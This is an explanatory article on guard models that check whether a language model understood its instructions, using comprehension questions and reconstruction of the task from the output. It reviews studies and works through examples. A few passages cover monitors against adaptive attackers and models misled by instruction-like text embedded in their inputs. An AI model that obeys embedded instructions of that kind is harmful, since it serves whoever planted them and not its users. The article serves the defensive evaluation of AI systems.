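# Checking whether a language model understood its instructions, as a way to detect unreliable outputs

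## What a comprehension check is and which errors it can catch

Large language models write fluently whether or not they have understood the task. In a comprehension check, a second model, or a second call to the same one, tests whether the first model can state and apply its instructions. A failed test warns the user that the output may be unreliable. Nobody needs to know the right output in advance, because the answers to the test questions come from the instructions. However, the check can miss errors made by a model that understands its instructions but doesn't follow them.

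Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a supply contract in at most 100 words without naming the parties. The contract is between two companies, and either can end it with 60 days' notice. The summary can go wrong in four ways.

The model may misread a requirement. If it takes "the parties" to mean the two people who signed, it will remove their names and leave the companies' names in. A comprehension check is most likely to catch this kind of error. If asked whether the summary may mention the companies, the model will answer yes when the right answer is no.

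A model may lose a requirement partway through a task. For example, it may read a ban on names correctly, work through forty pages of contract, and then use names anyway. Whether a check catches this depends on when it runs. If the question comes before the contract, the model will answer correctly and the check will miss the later error. If it comes afterwards, the answer may expose the loss, or the question itself may prompt the model to apply the rule again.

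A model may understand a requirement but fail to carry it out. For example, it may write a 112-word summary even though it would correctly give the limit as 100 words if asked. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 36 kinds of requirement that a program can verify, and treats near misses, such as 48 words when the prompt asked for 50, as a sign that the model understood. Counting the words would reveal such an error, but asking about the instructions would not, which should worry anyone building a guard.

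A model may also follow every instruction but get facts wrong. For example, its summary of a contract may have 85 words and name nobody, as instructed, but wrongly give the notice period as 30 days. A check that covers only the instructions will miss this error. Asking the model questions about the contract would catch it if the model had misread the notice clause, but not if it had read the clause correctly and made the mistake while writing. Catching a writing mistake requires comparing each claim in the summary with the contract.

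Researchers who classify real failures make similar distinctions. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, gave conflicting instructions from different sources to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They classified each failure by the first stage that went wrong. Either the reasoning omitted or misstated an instruction, or it chose the wrong instruction to obey, or it was correct but the answer broke the rule anyway. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, distinguish partly understood instructions from forgotten ones but allow one failed run to belong to several categories. That seems right. If a contract summary wrongly includes a company's name, the model may have misread the instruction, forgotten it or made a mistake in carrying it out, and the summary alone doesn't show which.

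### Target, guard, comprehension, compliance, correctness

The *target model* is the one whose output somebody wants to rely on. The *guard model* tests the target or its output and raises a flag when a test fails.

*Comprehension* here means that the target can correctly state what its instructions require, answer questions about them and apply them to small cases that a guard can set, such as deciding whether a sample sentence would break the ban on names. This definition is purely behavioural. Philosophers disagree about whether language models understand anything, but a guard can work without settling that question.

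*Compliance* means that the output does what the instructions require, whether or not the target can explain them. *Correctness* means that the output is true or solves the problem. The summary with the wrong notice period complies but is incorrect. An output can also be correct without complying, which is easier to overlook. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) describes a test for this, in which small models get the same input under two instructions, one asking for the usual task and one for a clearly defined alternative. A model that gives the usual right answer under the altered instruction can do the usual task but has not followed the instruction, and a grader using the usual answer key would still give it full credit.

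### Where a guard can act

A guard can run before the target writes anything, either asking the target questions about the request or checking the request itself for contradictions. Stopping a misreading this early takes little compute, but the guard can't detect errors the target makes later, while writing. A guard that runs after the draft is written can catch any failure that shows in the text, but it delays the response.

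Kariyappa and Suh compared a monitor that checks the input with one that checks the output. The input monitor runs alongside the target model and checks only whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. If it does, the target starts again with a warning. The output monitor reads the finished draft and sends it back for rewriting if it breaks a rule. On requests without conflicts, the input monitor raised the median response time by 17% and the output monitor by 48%. The output monitor did better on ordinary formatting and wording rules in long conversations, where it cut violations by 81% to 99% across three models. But against attackers who kept adjusting their messages, the input monitor reduced successful attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.3 by 45% and the output monitor by 30%. These figures measure detection and repair together, so they are only limited evidence about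 detection alone.

The third position matters for *agents*, models that act in steps by running commands, editing files or operating a website. Wang and colleagues describe an agent told to change file permissions "except those of mine". It misread the exception and changed the permissions everywhere. A guard that looked at the final report would have run only after the damage was done, so it makes sense to check an agent before any step that is hard to undo.

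### How to score a guard

Suppose a guard reviews 1,000 outputs, and people then inspect them all and find 100 unreliable. The numbers below are invented.

| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable output | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Sound output | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The *detection rate*, which many papers call recall, is the share of unreliable outputs that the guard flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. The other 30 are *false passes*. The 90 sound outputs that the guard flags are *false alarms*, 10% of all sound outputs. *Precision* is the share of flags that are right, here 70 of 160, or 44%. Most of the flags are wrong, even though the guard passes 90% of sound outputs, because sound outputs are much more common than unreliable ones. The same guard would have higher precision on a target that produced a larger share of unreliable outputs.

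Many guards produce a risk score instead of a yes or no, and the user chooses the threshold for flagging an output. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the score separates bad outputs from good ones across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad output gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The guard in the table has only two scores, flag and pass, and its AUROC is 0.80. Even a high AUROC isn't enough to predict how many false alarms a particular threshold will produce.

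*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two raters, such as a guard and a human, after allowing for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The guard and the human inspectors agree on 880 of the 1,000 outputs, or 88%. But the guard flags 16% of outputs and the humans reject 10%, and two raters labelling at random at those rates would agree 77.2% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.772) / (1 − 0.772), or about 0.47. The main reason for using kappa is that a guard that never flagged anything would agree with the humans on 90% of outputs but score a kappa of zero.

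Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.61 between human annotators who labelled failed agent runs, and 0.84 between the humans and an *LLM judge*, a language model that labels runs from a written brief. They compared 40 runs, so a few different labels would shift either number. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose plain percentage agreement instead, because kappa can be low even when raters nearly always agree if one category is far more common than the rest. It is best to see both kappa and percentage agreement.

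### How often misreading is the cause

A comprehension check is worth running only if misreading causes a fair share of the errors. The most detailed count of errors by type comes from mathematics. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a standard collection of school and early university problems. They read the model's reasoning on 583 problems it got wrong and sorted the errors by hand into 21 classes.

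Errors in understanding the problem came up 185 times, equal to 32% of the 583 problems. Within that group:

- the model ignored a condition 53 times (9%);
- it invented a condition 31 times (5%);
- it misinterpreted a condition 27 times (5%);
- it misread a figure, table or graph 69 times (12%);
- it mistook a range, quantity or comparison 5 times (1%).

Faulty logic was more common, at 230, and slips in arithmetic or algebra accounted for 135. Some problems fall into more than one class, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

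In one case where the model ignored a condition, it had to find the smallest number of eggs a friend could have, given that the friend owns at least 200 and that packing them in boxes of 12 or in boxes of 13 leaves one over. The model answered 157, which meets both packing conditions but is below 200. The right answer is 313. The model had begun by restating the problem and had left out the minimum of 200, so a check that compared the restatement with the original could have caught the error at that point.

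By these counts, a guard that caught every ignored, invented or misinterpreted condition would catch at most 19% of the wrong answers. Even a guard that caught every understanding error would miss more than two thirds of the wrong answers. The counts come from one model on one kind of task, and annotators working from written reasoning can't always tell whether the model missed a condition from the start or dropped it later.

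Yoshida and colleagues also added five reminders to the prompt, including one to check whether the model had extracted all the conditions in the text. On 4,300 problems, the average number of wrong answers fell from 1,111 to 1,079 for Llama, and from 692 to 443 for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They didn't sort the remaining errors by class, so we don't know how much of the gain came from better reading.

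Other counts are similar. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, had graduates annotate 1,236 long solutions by models such as DeepSeek-R1. Understanding errors made up 15.7% of errors in mathematics, 12.6% in programming, 19% in general reasoning and 20.4% in physics, chemistry and biology. The science figure includes trouble with scientific concepts, which is more a gap in knowledge than a misread instruction.

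The share looks higher in everyday work, but a guard can't catch a good part of it. Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which the developer visibly objected to what the agent did. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 27% of the episodes and broken an explicit constraint in 38%; only 4% were traced to context lost between turns. In 44% of the misread cases, however, the request itself had left something important unspecified. For example, a developer asks for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and gets an endless scroll. No guard can mark that reading wrong from the instructions alone, because they don't say which kind of pagination the developer wants. At best, it can detect the gap and prompt a question to the developer. The 44% is a rough figure because a language model labeled the causes, and its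 labels matched the experts' 72% of the time.

The highest shares of failures caused by misunderstanding come from robotics. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) covers two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Misunderstanding the task accounted for 47% of the instructions that one model failed and 50% of those that the other failed. Typically, the model had applied a spatial phrase to the camera image instead of the table. A single annotator assigned these labels.

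### Input text that looks like an instruction

A model can misread its whole task when the material it has to process is itself a request. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*. They combined four instructions (rewrite, proofread, translate, change the style) with five kinds of input (reasoning questions, coding requests, mathematics problems, questions that test for social bias, and a passage followed by a question about it), with 100 items for each of the 20 combinations. They tested six models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, and also used GPT-4o to judge the outputs by answering two or three yes-or-no questions about each.

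The models often did the wrong job. When the instruction was to proofread the sentence "Write a JavaScript function" and what followed it, GPT-4o wrote the function. Average accuracy across the six models depended heavily on the input:

| Input text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | 74% |
| Coding request | 61% |
| Reasoning question | 49% |
| Bias question | 21% |
| Passage with a question | 5% |

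GPT-4o scored zero on three of the four instructions when the input was a passage with a question, and 7% on the fourth, translation. One of the tested models also judged the outputs, but Hwang and colleagues confirmed the worst result without it by comparing lengths. A rewritten or translated passage should be about as long as the original, but most outputs were under 200 tokens (word fragments), while the inputs were many hundreds of tokens long.

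Accuracy fell as inputs got longer. GPT-4o correctly translated 31% of items averaging 362 tokens and 2% of items averaging 3,007. Explicitly telling Llama-3.1-70B to treat any embedded question as plain text raised its accuracy on translating passages with questions to only 13%. Putting the instruction after the input cut the same model's accuracy on coding requests from 82% to 8%.

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer models still have the problem. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed this with a subtler test in *The Curse of Helpfulness*. They hid three stray notes in each text, of the sort that real documents contain, such as an editor's comment or a leftover "Output as JSON". An output passed only if it did the task, kept the right format and ignored all three notes. Within Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, the pass rate fell from 66% for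 the smallest model to 38% for the largest. Switching reasoning on helped the largest models and hurt most of the smaller ones. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the stronger models tested, but no model was fully robust.

Both studies scored only outputs, so they don't show whether a model that answered a question instead of translating it had mistaken its task or could still have said, if asked, that the task was to translate. A guard that questions the target model can catch the error only if the model mistook its task. A guard that reads the output can catch it more easily in either case, because a one-line answer is easy to tell from a translated page.

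## Asking the target model questions about its instructions

A guard can find out whether the target has mistaken its task by questioning it. "Did you understand?" is a poor question, because a model that has misread a rule can still answer yes. A comprehension question has a known answer, such as the maximum length of the summary, so the guard can mark the reply. The check has five steps:

1. The guard lists each requirement in the instructions separately.
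2. It writes at least one question about each requirement and records the right answer.
3. It copies the conversation and puts the questions to the target in the copy.
4. It marks the replies against the recorded answers.
5. If the score falls below a set mark, it flags the output, or stops the target before it writes one.

Asking the questions in a copy of the conversation keeps them from affecting the real work. In the main conversation, they could remind the target of a rule it would otherwise have dropped. That might improve the output, but the replies would no longer show how the target performs without help. It also makes sense to use a separate copy for each question, since one question can reveal the answer to another. However, models usually choose their words partly at random, so the target can interpret an ambiguous instruction differently in the copy than in the real conversation.

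### A worked example

In the contract example, one target interprets the ban on naming the parties as covering only the two people who signed. The guard sends this target five questions.

| Question | Right answer | Target's reply | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should you write a summary, a translation or a list of corrections? | A summary | A summary | Right |
| What is the maximum length? | 100 words | 100 words | Right |
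| Would a summary of 104 words be acceptable? | No | No | Right |
| May the summary name the two companies? | No | Yes | Wrong |
| Would "Either company can end the contract with 60 days' notice" break a rule? | No | No | Right |

The target scores 80%. If the pass mark is 80%, the guard lets the output through, and the summary names both companies. Averaging is a poor way to score requirements that must all hold, because four right answers about other matters don't make up for the wrong one. A stricter guard would flag the output after any wrong answer about an essential requirement.

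If a target that has understood everything still gets 5% of questions wrong, a guard that requires five right answers will raise a false alarm 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). One remedy is to follow a wrong answer with a differently worded question about the same requirement, and raise the flag only if the target fails both. If the errors are independent, false alarms fall to about 1%. The real figure will probably be higher, because a model that gets one question wrong is more likely to get a similar one wrong. A target that has misread the requirement should fail the second question too. For example, if one of the companies is called Northfield Mills, the guard can ask whether a summary beginning "Northfield Mills will supply" would break a rule, and this target will again get it wrong.

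The wrong answer also shows what to fix in the instructions. The guard can add a line explaining that the parties are the two companies, then test the target again before it writes anything.

### Choosing the questions

The second question in the table is a *recall* question. The target can copy the answer from the instructions without understanding it. If the guard had asked "What must the summary leave out?", the target would have replied "the names of the parties", which is correct but doesn't reveal the misreading. A restatement probe, which asks the target to repeat all its instructions, has the same weakness. *Application* questions give the target a small case to decide. In the example, only an application question revealed how the target had interpreted "the parties".

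Application questions can accidentally test other skills. Suppose the guard pastes in a text of 104 words and asks whether it is within the word limit. The target might understand the limit but answer wrongly because it can't count words. A good case is one that any model would get right if it had understood the instruction.

The guard must also decide whether to offer a choice of answers. Open questions don't hint at the answer, but unless the answer is a number or a name, the guard has to judge free text and may get it wrong. Multiple-choice replies are easy to mark, but the options can suggest an interpretation the target had not considered. A target that guesses on a yes-or-no question will also be right half the time. Asking two such questions about the same requirement cuts the chance of passing by luck to a quarter.

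A question asked before the target reads the contract can't reveal a rule lost during the reading. If the question comes after the draft, the target may just answer in line with what it wrote. A useful compromise is to copy the conversation after the target has read the whole contract but before it starts writing, and ask the question in the copy. This still misses anything the target loses while writing, so in a long agent task the guard would have to ask again at intervals.

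Checking the target's answers also requires knowing the right ones. In a game or a database task, a program can often work them out. A person who wrote the instructions knows what they meant, but few users will want to write questions and answers for every request. Usually the guard will have to write the answers itself, so it can make the same mistake as the target. An answer key also can't settle a point that the instructions leave open, such as the kind of pagination the developer wanted.

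The questions can also cover material supplied with the instructions, such as the contract's notice clause. Most experiments so far have used both kinds of question, some about the rules of a game and others about the record of play.

### The first tests, in a prisoner's dilemma

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) studied how language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They introduced the method because they had no other way to tell whether the models had understood the game. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The moves alone don't show whether a model has understood these rules, because any series of moves is legal and could be part of some strategy. Earlier researchers had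 asked models to explain their moves, but Fontana and colleagues objected that a model that hasn't understood the instructions can also make up an explanation.

Their prompt contained the rules, the history of the game, and a request for the next move. To test a model, they replaced only the request with a question. They built the questions from eight templates.

| Subject | What the question asks for |
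|---|---|
| Rules | The lowest or highest payoff possible in one round |
| Rules | The moves a player may make |
| Rules | A player's payoff for a given pair of moves |
| Time | The number of the current round |
| Time | A player's move in a given round |
| Time | A player's points in a given round |
| State | How many times a player has made a given move |
| State | A player's total points so far |

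They ran three games of 100 rounds against an opponent that moved at random, though the caption to their results gives 100 games. In every round, they asked every question the templates could produce. In round 50, for example, the template about past moves produces 98 questions, one for each player in each of the 49 earlier rounds. All the answers come from the game record, so nobody has to write them by hand.

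Fontana and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, as well as GPT-3.5. On most types of question, the models answered 80% to 100% correctly. These scores are for the final prompt, which worked best of the several versions the researchers tried on Llama 2. It also gave very high scores with the other two models.

An early version of the prompt listed what had happened in each round but gave no totals, so Llama 2 had to add up the whole list to answer questions about how often a player had made a move and how many points each player had. It did badly on these questions, but its accuracy was nearly perfect once the prompt stated the totals.

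This improved the prompt, since the model now had figures it could rely on. It is weaker evidence that the model's understanding improved, because the model now only had to look up a number instead of calculating a sum. Llama 2 may have understood the game before and been bad at addition. A guard using the early scores could justifiably have flagged any decision that depended on the totals as unreliable, but those scores didn't show that the model had misread the rules.

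By contrast, telling the model to think step by step did not raise its scores. Fontana and colleagues say they had only experience and instinct to guide their changes to the prompt.

They also ran what amounts to an application test. Against an opponent that always defects, the only sensible move is to defect, because cooperating earns nothing and defecting earns a point. When the prompt contained the full history, Llama 2 started defecting after five to ten rounds, but it gradually went back to cooperating and did so in every round after round 50, a problem that a ten-round test would have missed. When the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting to the end.

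GPT-3.5 did very well on the comprehension questions but still played badly against this opponent. It was slow to start defecting and eventually settled into cooperating in about a fifth of the rounds, although the prompt told it that a player's aim is to collect as many points as possible. None of the eight question templates covers that aim, so the mismatch between the model's answers and its play may come from the choice of questions as much as from the model. A guard can have the same flaw if it asks about every rule but not about the task's goal.

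### Screening models for the naming game

Three later papers used the same templates for the naming game, in which two players drawn at random from a group each pick a word from a list. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each player remembers only its own last few rounds. Researchers use the game to study how a group settles on a shared convention without anyone in charge. As in the prisoner's dilemma, every allowed word is a plausible move, so a strange choice doesn't prove that a model has misunderstood.

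For each model they tested, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, picked a few players, usually eight, from one finished run of the game. They rebuilt each player's memory at every turn and asked all the questions at each one, which gave about 100 test turns per model. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually scored close to 100%. Llama 2 was the only model to score below 80% on any type of question. It did so when asked how often a player had chosen a given word, and it often counted the wrong player's choices or both players' choices together.

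In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) instead generated 100 players with random histories for each of four models, including GPT-4o. They again found that the models were weakest at counting. Real histories match what the model will face in use, but they can be repetitive, especially once the whole group has settled on one word. Random histories cover situations that seldom come up in play and might confuse the model when they do.

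Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) report the most complete scores in *Indirect tipping*. They screened four open models, again with 100 random memories each. The table shows the share of correct answers for the five question types on which the models differed noticeably.

| Question | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for a given pair of choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
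| A player's word in a given round | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A player's points in a given round | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| How often a player chose a given word | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| A player's total points | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

All four models scored lowest on counting and at least 0.99 on everything else, such as giving the number of the current round. The players in this experiment remembered at most three rounds, so the models never had to count higher than three, but Llama-3.2-3B still got about a third of the counting questions wrong.

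The prompt probably explains part of this. It states the player's current score but not how often each word has come up, so the model can look up the score but has to work out the count. Fontana and colleagues found the same contrast when they added running totals. The prompt doesn't explain everything, however, because many of the wrong answers came from mixing up the two players, as Llama 2 had done. That is a failure of reading, and it could well affect how a model plays, so a guard should keep the wrong answers as well as the target's score on the questions. If a player chose a word twice and the target says three times, it may have miscounted, but if three is the other player's count, it has probably confused the players.

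Flint and colleagues judged that all four models understood the prompt well. They report no pass mark and no model that failed, so it isn't clear what score would have ruled a model out. Setting a pass mark for each type of question in advance would have made the screening more informative, because a score of 0.68 on counting questions matters much more if players need to count.

### Predicting a misreading before the message is sent

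The game researchers used comprehension questions to choose models and prompts. None of them used a low score to flag a particular output and then checked whether it was bad, so their work doesn't show how often such a check would catch bad outputs or flag good ones. The closest test comes from research on models that send instructions to other models.

Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, set out to estimate, before a message goes out, how likely the receiving model is to misread it. They define the risk as a probability:

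risk = P(task the receiver infers ≠ task the sender intended | message, intended task, context, receiver)

The definition includes the receiver because one model may misinterpret a message that another would not. It doesn't cover whether the receiver can do the task, so a model that interprets a request correctly but lacks the knowledge to fulfill it has a low interpretation risk.

They measured misreading with a multiple-choice question. The messages were factual questions from six existing collections. For each message, the receiver chose which of three descriptions fitted it best: the intended task, a similar but different task, or "none of these". For example, if the message asked for the name of a particular thing, the wrong description might be of a question about the thing's category. Each receiver took this test six times per message, in separate calls, with new wording and a new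 order of options. It answered the factual question in another call, without seeing the options.

Yang and colleagues tested five open models on 6,629 messages. The misreading rate ranged from 1.7% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 to 10.7% for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Nano. Much of that difference came from the order of the options. Nemotron chose the wrong description 24.5% of the time when the right one came last, compared with 3.1% when it came first and 4.5% when it came second. Without the tests that put the right description last, Nemotron's rate drops to 3.8%, and Mistral Small has the highest rate, at 5.5%.

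Shuffling the options, the usual precaution, didn't solve this. It spread Nemotron's bias evenly over all the messages and left the average too high. Repeating the whole test didn't help either. With randomness switched off, the misreading rate on each collection changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point across five repeats. Anyone building a multiple-choice guard should first check whether the target's errors depend on the position of the right answer.

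Yang and colleagues recorded each receiver's reading and answer for every message. They did not build a guard that flags answers, but we can calculate from their percentages how one would have done on 1,000 typical cases.

| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver misread the task | 30 | 14 | 44 |
| Receiver read the task correctly | 564 | 392 | 956 |
| Total | 594 | 406 | 1,000 |

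A guard that flagged every misreading would have caught 30 of the 594 wrong answers, or 5%. Of the answers it flagged, 68% would have been wrong, compared with 59% of all answers. Its AUROC would have been about 0.51, barely better than chance. The separate collections gave similar results. On five of the six, the share of wrong answers after a misreading was within five percentage points of the share after a correct reading.

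This result is discouraging for comprehension checks, though the task was hard for them. The instruction was a single short question, which leaves little to misread, and most of the wrong answers probably came from not knowing the fact. The test also looked for only one wrong reading per message. Some misreadings did not affect the score because an answer counted as right if it contained the accepted answer anywhere. Summarizing a contract under several rules offers more chances to misread, and more of the failures would come from misreading. Even so, the figures show that a guard's value depends heavily on the task, and that passing a comprehension test is no evidence that the model knows the answer.

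Misreadings themselves were easier to predict. Yang and colleagues trained a small network on past test results to score a new message for a particular receiver without querying that receiver. It ranked one receiver's messages by risk with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.55 for a language model that judged only whether the message looked ambiguous. One model's judgment of whether a message is unclear therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether another model will misread it.

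They then used what they had learned to reword messages. On 1,579 questions, this cut misreadings from 4.2% to 2.3%, while a general rewrite for clarity cut them only to 3.9%. Nearly all the successful versions kept the question and added a line stating what kind of answer to give, such as "Give the name of the Italian fashion designer." As with the running totals in the prisoner's dilemma, the best repair was to write down what the model would otherwise have had to work out. The share of wrong answers fell only slightly, from 59.3% to 58.3%.

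Yang and colleagues also tested when questioning a receiver is useful. In their last experiment, the sender wasn't told which of the five models it was writing to, but could ask the receiver one test question before choosing among several versions of a message. Asking every time raised the sender's accuracy at identifying the model from 25% to 44%, but reduced misreadings only from 3.84% to 3.80%, because the best version was usually the same for every model. Asking only when the reply could change the choice of message reduced misreadings to 3.79%, with fewer than a fifth as many questions. A guard can likewise skip questions whose answers wouldn't affect what it does next. For example, if a program is going to count the words in the summary anyway, the guard has little need to ask the target about the word limit.

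## Reconstructing the instructions from the output

A *reconstruction check* tests the target model's output, whereas comprehension questions test how the model reads its instructions. The guard infers from the output alone what task would have produced it, then compares that task with the real one. If a user asks the target to translate a question and it answers the question instead, the guard will probably infer that the task was to answer the question, which doesn't match the user's request.

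The original instructions serve as the answer key, so nobody has to write one. The guard also reads the finished text, so it can catch a rule that the target understood at first but stopped following partway through. The inference is the weak point because it works only if the output contains enough evidence of the task, and a guard that guesses wrongly will flag sound work.

### Comparing whole questions

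Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024), in *InterrogateLLM*, used reconstruction to find made-up answers to factual questions. Their method has five steps:

1. The target receives a few example questions with their answers, then the real question, and answers it.
2. The guard reverses each example, so that the answer comes before the question, and puts the target's answer at the end of the list.
3. A model continues the pattern by writing the question that fits the answer. It does this K times (five in the main experiments), with slightly more randomness each time.
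4. An embedding model turns the original question and each reconstruction into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
5. The guard averages the similarities between the original and the reconstructions, and flags the answer if the average falls below a threshold.

In symbols:

score = (1/K) × [cos(E(Q), E(Q₁)) + … + cos(E(Q), E(Q_K))]

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

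Q is the original question, Q₁ to Q_K are the reconstructions, and E turns a text into its vector. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Yehuda and colleagues set the threshold at 0.91 because that value separated matching from non-matching pairs in another collection of questions. If several models reconstruct the question, each writes K questions and the average covers them all.

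Suppose the target model is asked who acted in the 1995 film *Jumanji*. If its answer starts with Robin Williams, Jonathan Hyde and Kirsten Dunst, the reconstructing model can recover the title. If the target lists the cast of another film, the reconstructions will name that film or vary from run to run, and the score will drop. Comprehension questions would miss this error, but reconstruction can catch it only if the reconstructing model knows who was in which film.

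Yehuda and colleagues tested the method on the casts of 3,000 films, the authors and publication years of 3,000 books, and the capitals of 181 countries. They checked outputs from GPT-3 and two sizes of Llama 2, and used the same three models to reconstruct the instructions. The table gives AUROC for films and books.

| Target and task | Bad answers | Target reconstructs | All three models reconstruct | SelfCheckGPT | Question compared with answer |
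|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, films | 37% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 7B, films | 87% | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B, films | 72% | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3, books | 38% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 7B, books | 66% | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 13B, books | 58% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

SelfCheckGPT checks consistency by drawing several answers to the same question and looking for disagreement. The last column shows the results of comparing the question directly with the answer, without reconstructing anything. The questions about capitals were too easy to reveal differences between the methods, because GPT-3 made no mistakes on them and even the direct comparison reached at least 0.95 for the Llama models.

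When all three models are used together, reconstruction beats SelfCheckGPT by 0.03 to 0.06. The advantage mostly disappears when a Llama model reconstructs questions from its own answers, and the smaller Llama model does worse than SelfCheckGPT on books. GPT-3 alone does about as well on books as the three models together, so performance there probably depends on the reconstructing model's knowledge.

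When GPT-3 checked its own answers about films, using five reconstructions instead of one raised AUROC slightly, from 0.76 to 0.79, and varying the randomness raised it to 0.82.

These targets were wrong very often, which raises the guard's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong. For Llama 2 7B on films, the three-model guard had a balanced accuracy of 81.3%, the average of the share of wrong answers it flagged and the share of sound answers it passed. If both shares were 81.3%, its precision would be about 97%. With the same shares and a target that got 5% of answers wrong, its precision would be about 19%.

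The labels are also rough. A list of actors counted as bad if fewer than 80% of the distinct names across that list and the true cast appeared in both. A list of five real actors from a cast of ten would therefore be bad, although the target invented nobody. If the target instead adds one false name to a real cast, the list still leads back to the right film, so the check passes it. Yehuda and colleagues also saw models invent an answer and then recover the original question from it, because the same false association worked in both directions. Using several models made this less common.

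### Comparing conditions one by one

A single similarity score can hide a changed detail. For example, "Summarise the contract in 100 words" and "Summarise the contract in 1,000 words" are almost the same sentence. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested general-purpose comparison methods on 9,851 documents that models had edited and were supposed to have restored. They also scored each document against its original with a program written for that type of document, and compared the results. Embedding models and LLM judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly. When the document and its original were similar in length, the best general method, GPT-5.4 as a judge, had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the purpose-built programs.

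Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *RCoT*, had already found a way to compare details. Their method, short for "reversing chain-of-thought", checks step-by-step solutions to arithmetic problems:

1. A model reads the solution without the problem and writes the problem it seems to solve.
2. It splits the original problem and the reconstruction into lists of conditions.
3. For each original condition, it decides whether the condition follows from the reconstructed list. If not, the solution overlooked or changed it.
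4. For each reconstructed condition, it decides whether the condition follows from the original list. If not, the solution invented it.
5. It decides whether both problems end by asking the same thing. If not, the solution misread the question.

If any comparison fails, the model receives a list of the differences and revises its solution.

In one of their examples, ChatGPT dropped a condition from a word problem. Mary received 18 new potted plants yesterday. She already has 2 plants on each of her 40 window ledges, and tomorrow she will give away 1 plant from each ledge. How many will she have left? ChatGPT calculated 80 − 40 = 40, but the right answer is 58. From that solution, it reconstructed a problem in which Mary has 2 plants on each of 40 ledges and gives away 1 from each, with no mention of the 18 new plants.

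| Original problem | Reconstruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mary received 18 new plants | Not mentioned | Overlooked |
| She has 2 plants on each of 40 ledges | The same | Match |
| She will give away 1 plant from each ledge | The same | Match |
| How many plants will remain? | The same | Match |

The reconstruction also put the ledges in an apartment instead of the original's country home. Under the prompt, the model should leave out conditions that don't affect the calculation, so this difference shouldn't raise a flag. The check depends on the target showing its work, since nobody could recover the problem from the answer "40" alone.

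When a model changes a number from the problem, the error appears in both the overlooked and the invented lists. In one problem, Lana has 72 nickels and puts 8 in each stack, which makes 9 stacks. ChatGPT's solution used 5 per stack and got 14, so the comparison listed the 8 as overlooked and the 5 as invented.

Xue and colleagues tested ChatGPT and Llama-2-13B-Chat on seven problem sets. When the prompt contained no worked examples, checking and revising raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 1.1 to 5.0 percentage points and Llama's by 0.7 to 4.7. The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. The table shows ChatGPT's accuracy on school word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice algebra (AQuA) and simple one-step problems (SVAMP).

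| Version | GSM8K | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 79.0% | 51.3% | 76.7% |
| Full method | 82.0% | 55.5% | 79.6% |
| Without comparing the questions | 80.9% | 54.6% | 79.2% |
| Without comparing the conditions | 80.1% | 53.5% | 78.1% |
| Telling the model only that it was wrong | 80.0% | 52.3% | 78.9% |
| Comparing the two problems as whole texts | 74.2% | 49.6% | 76.1% |

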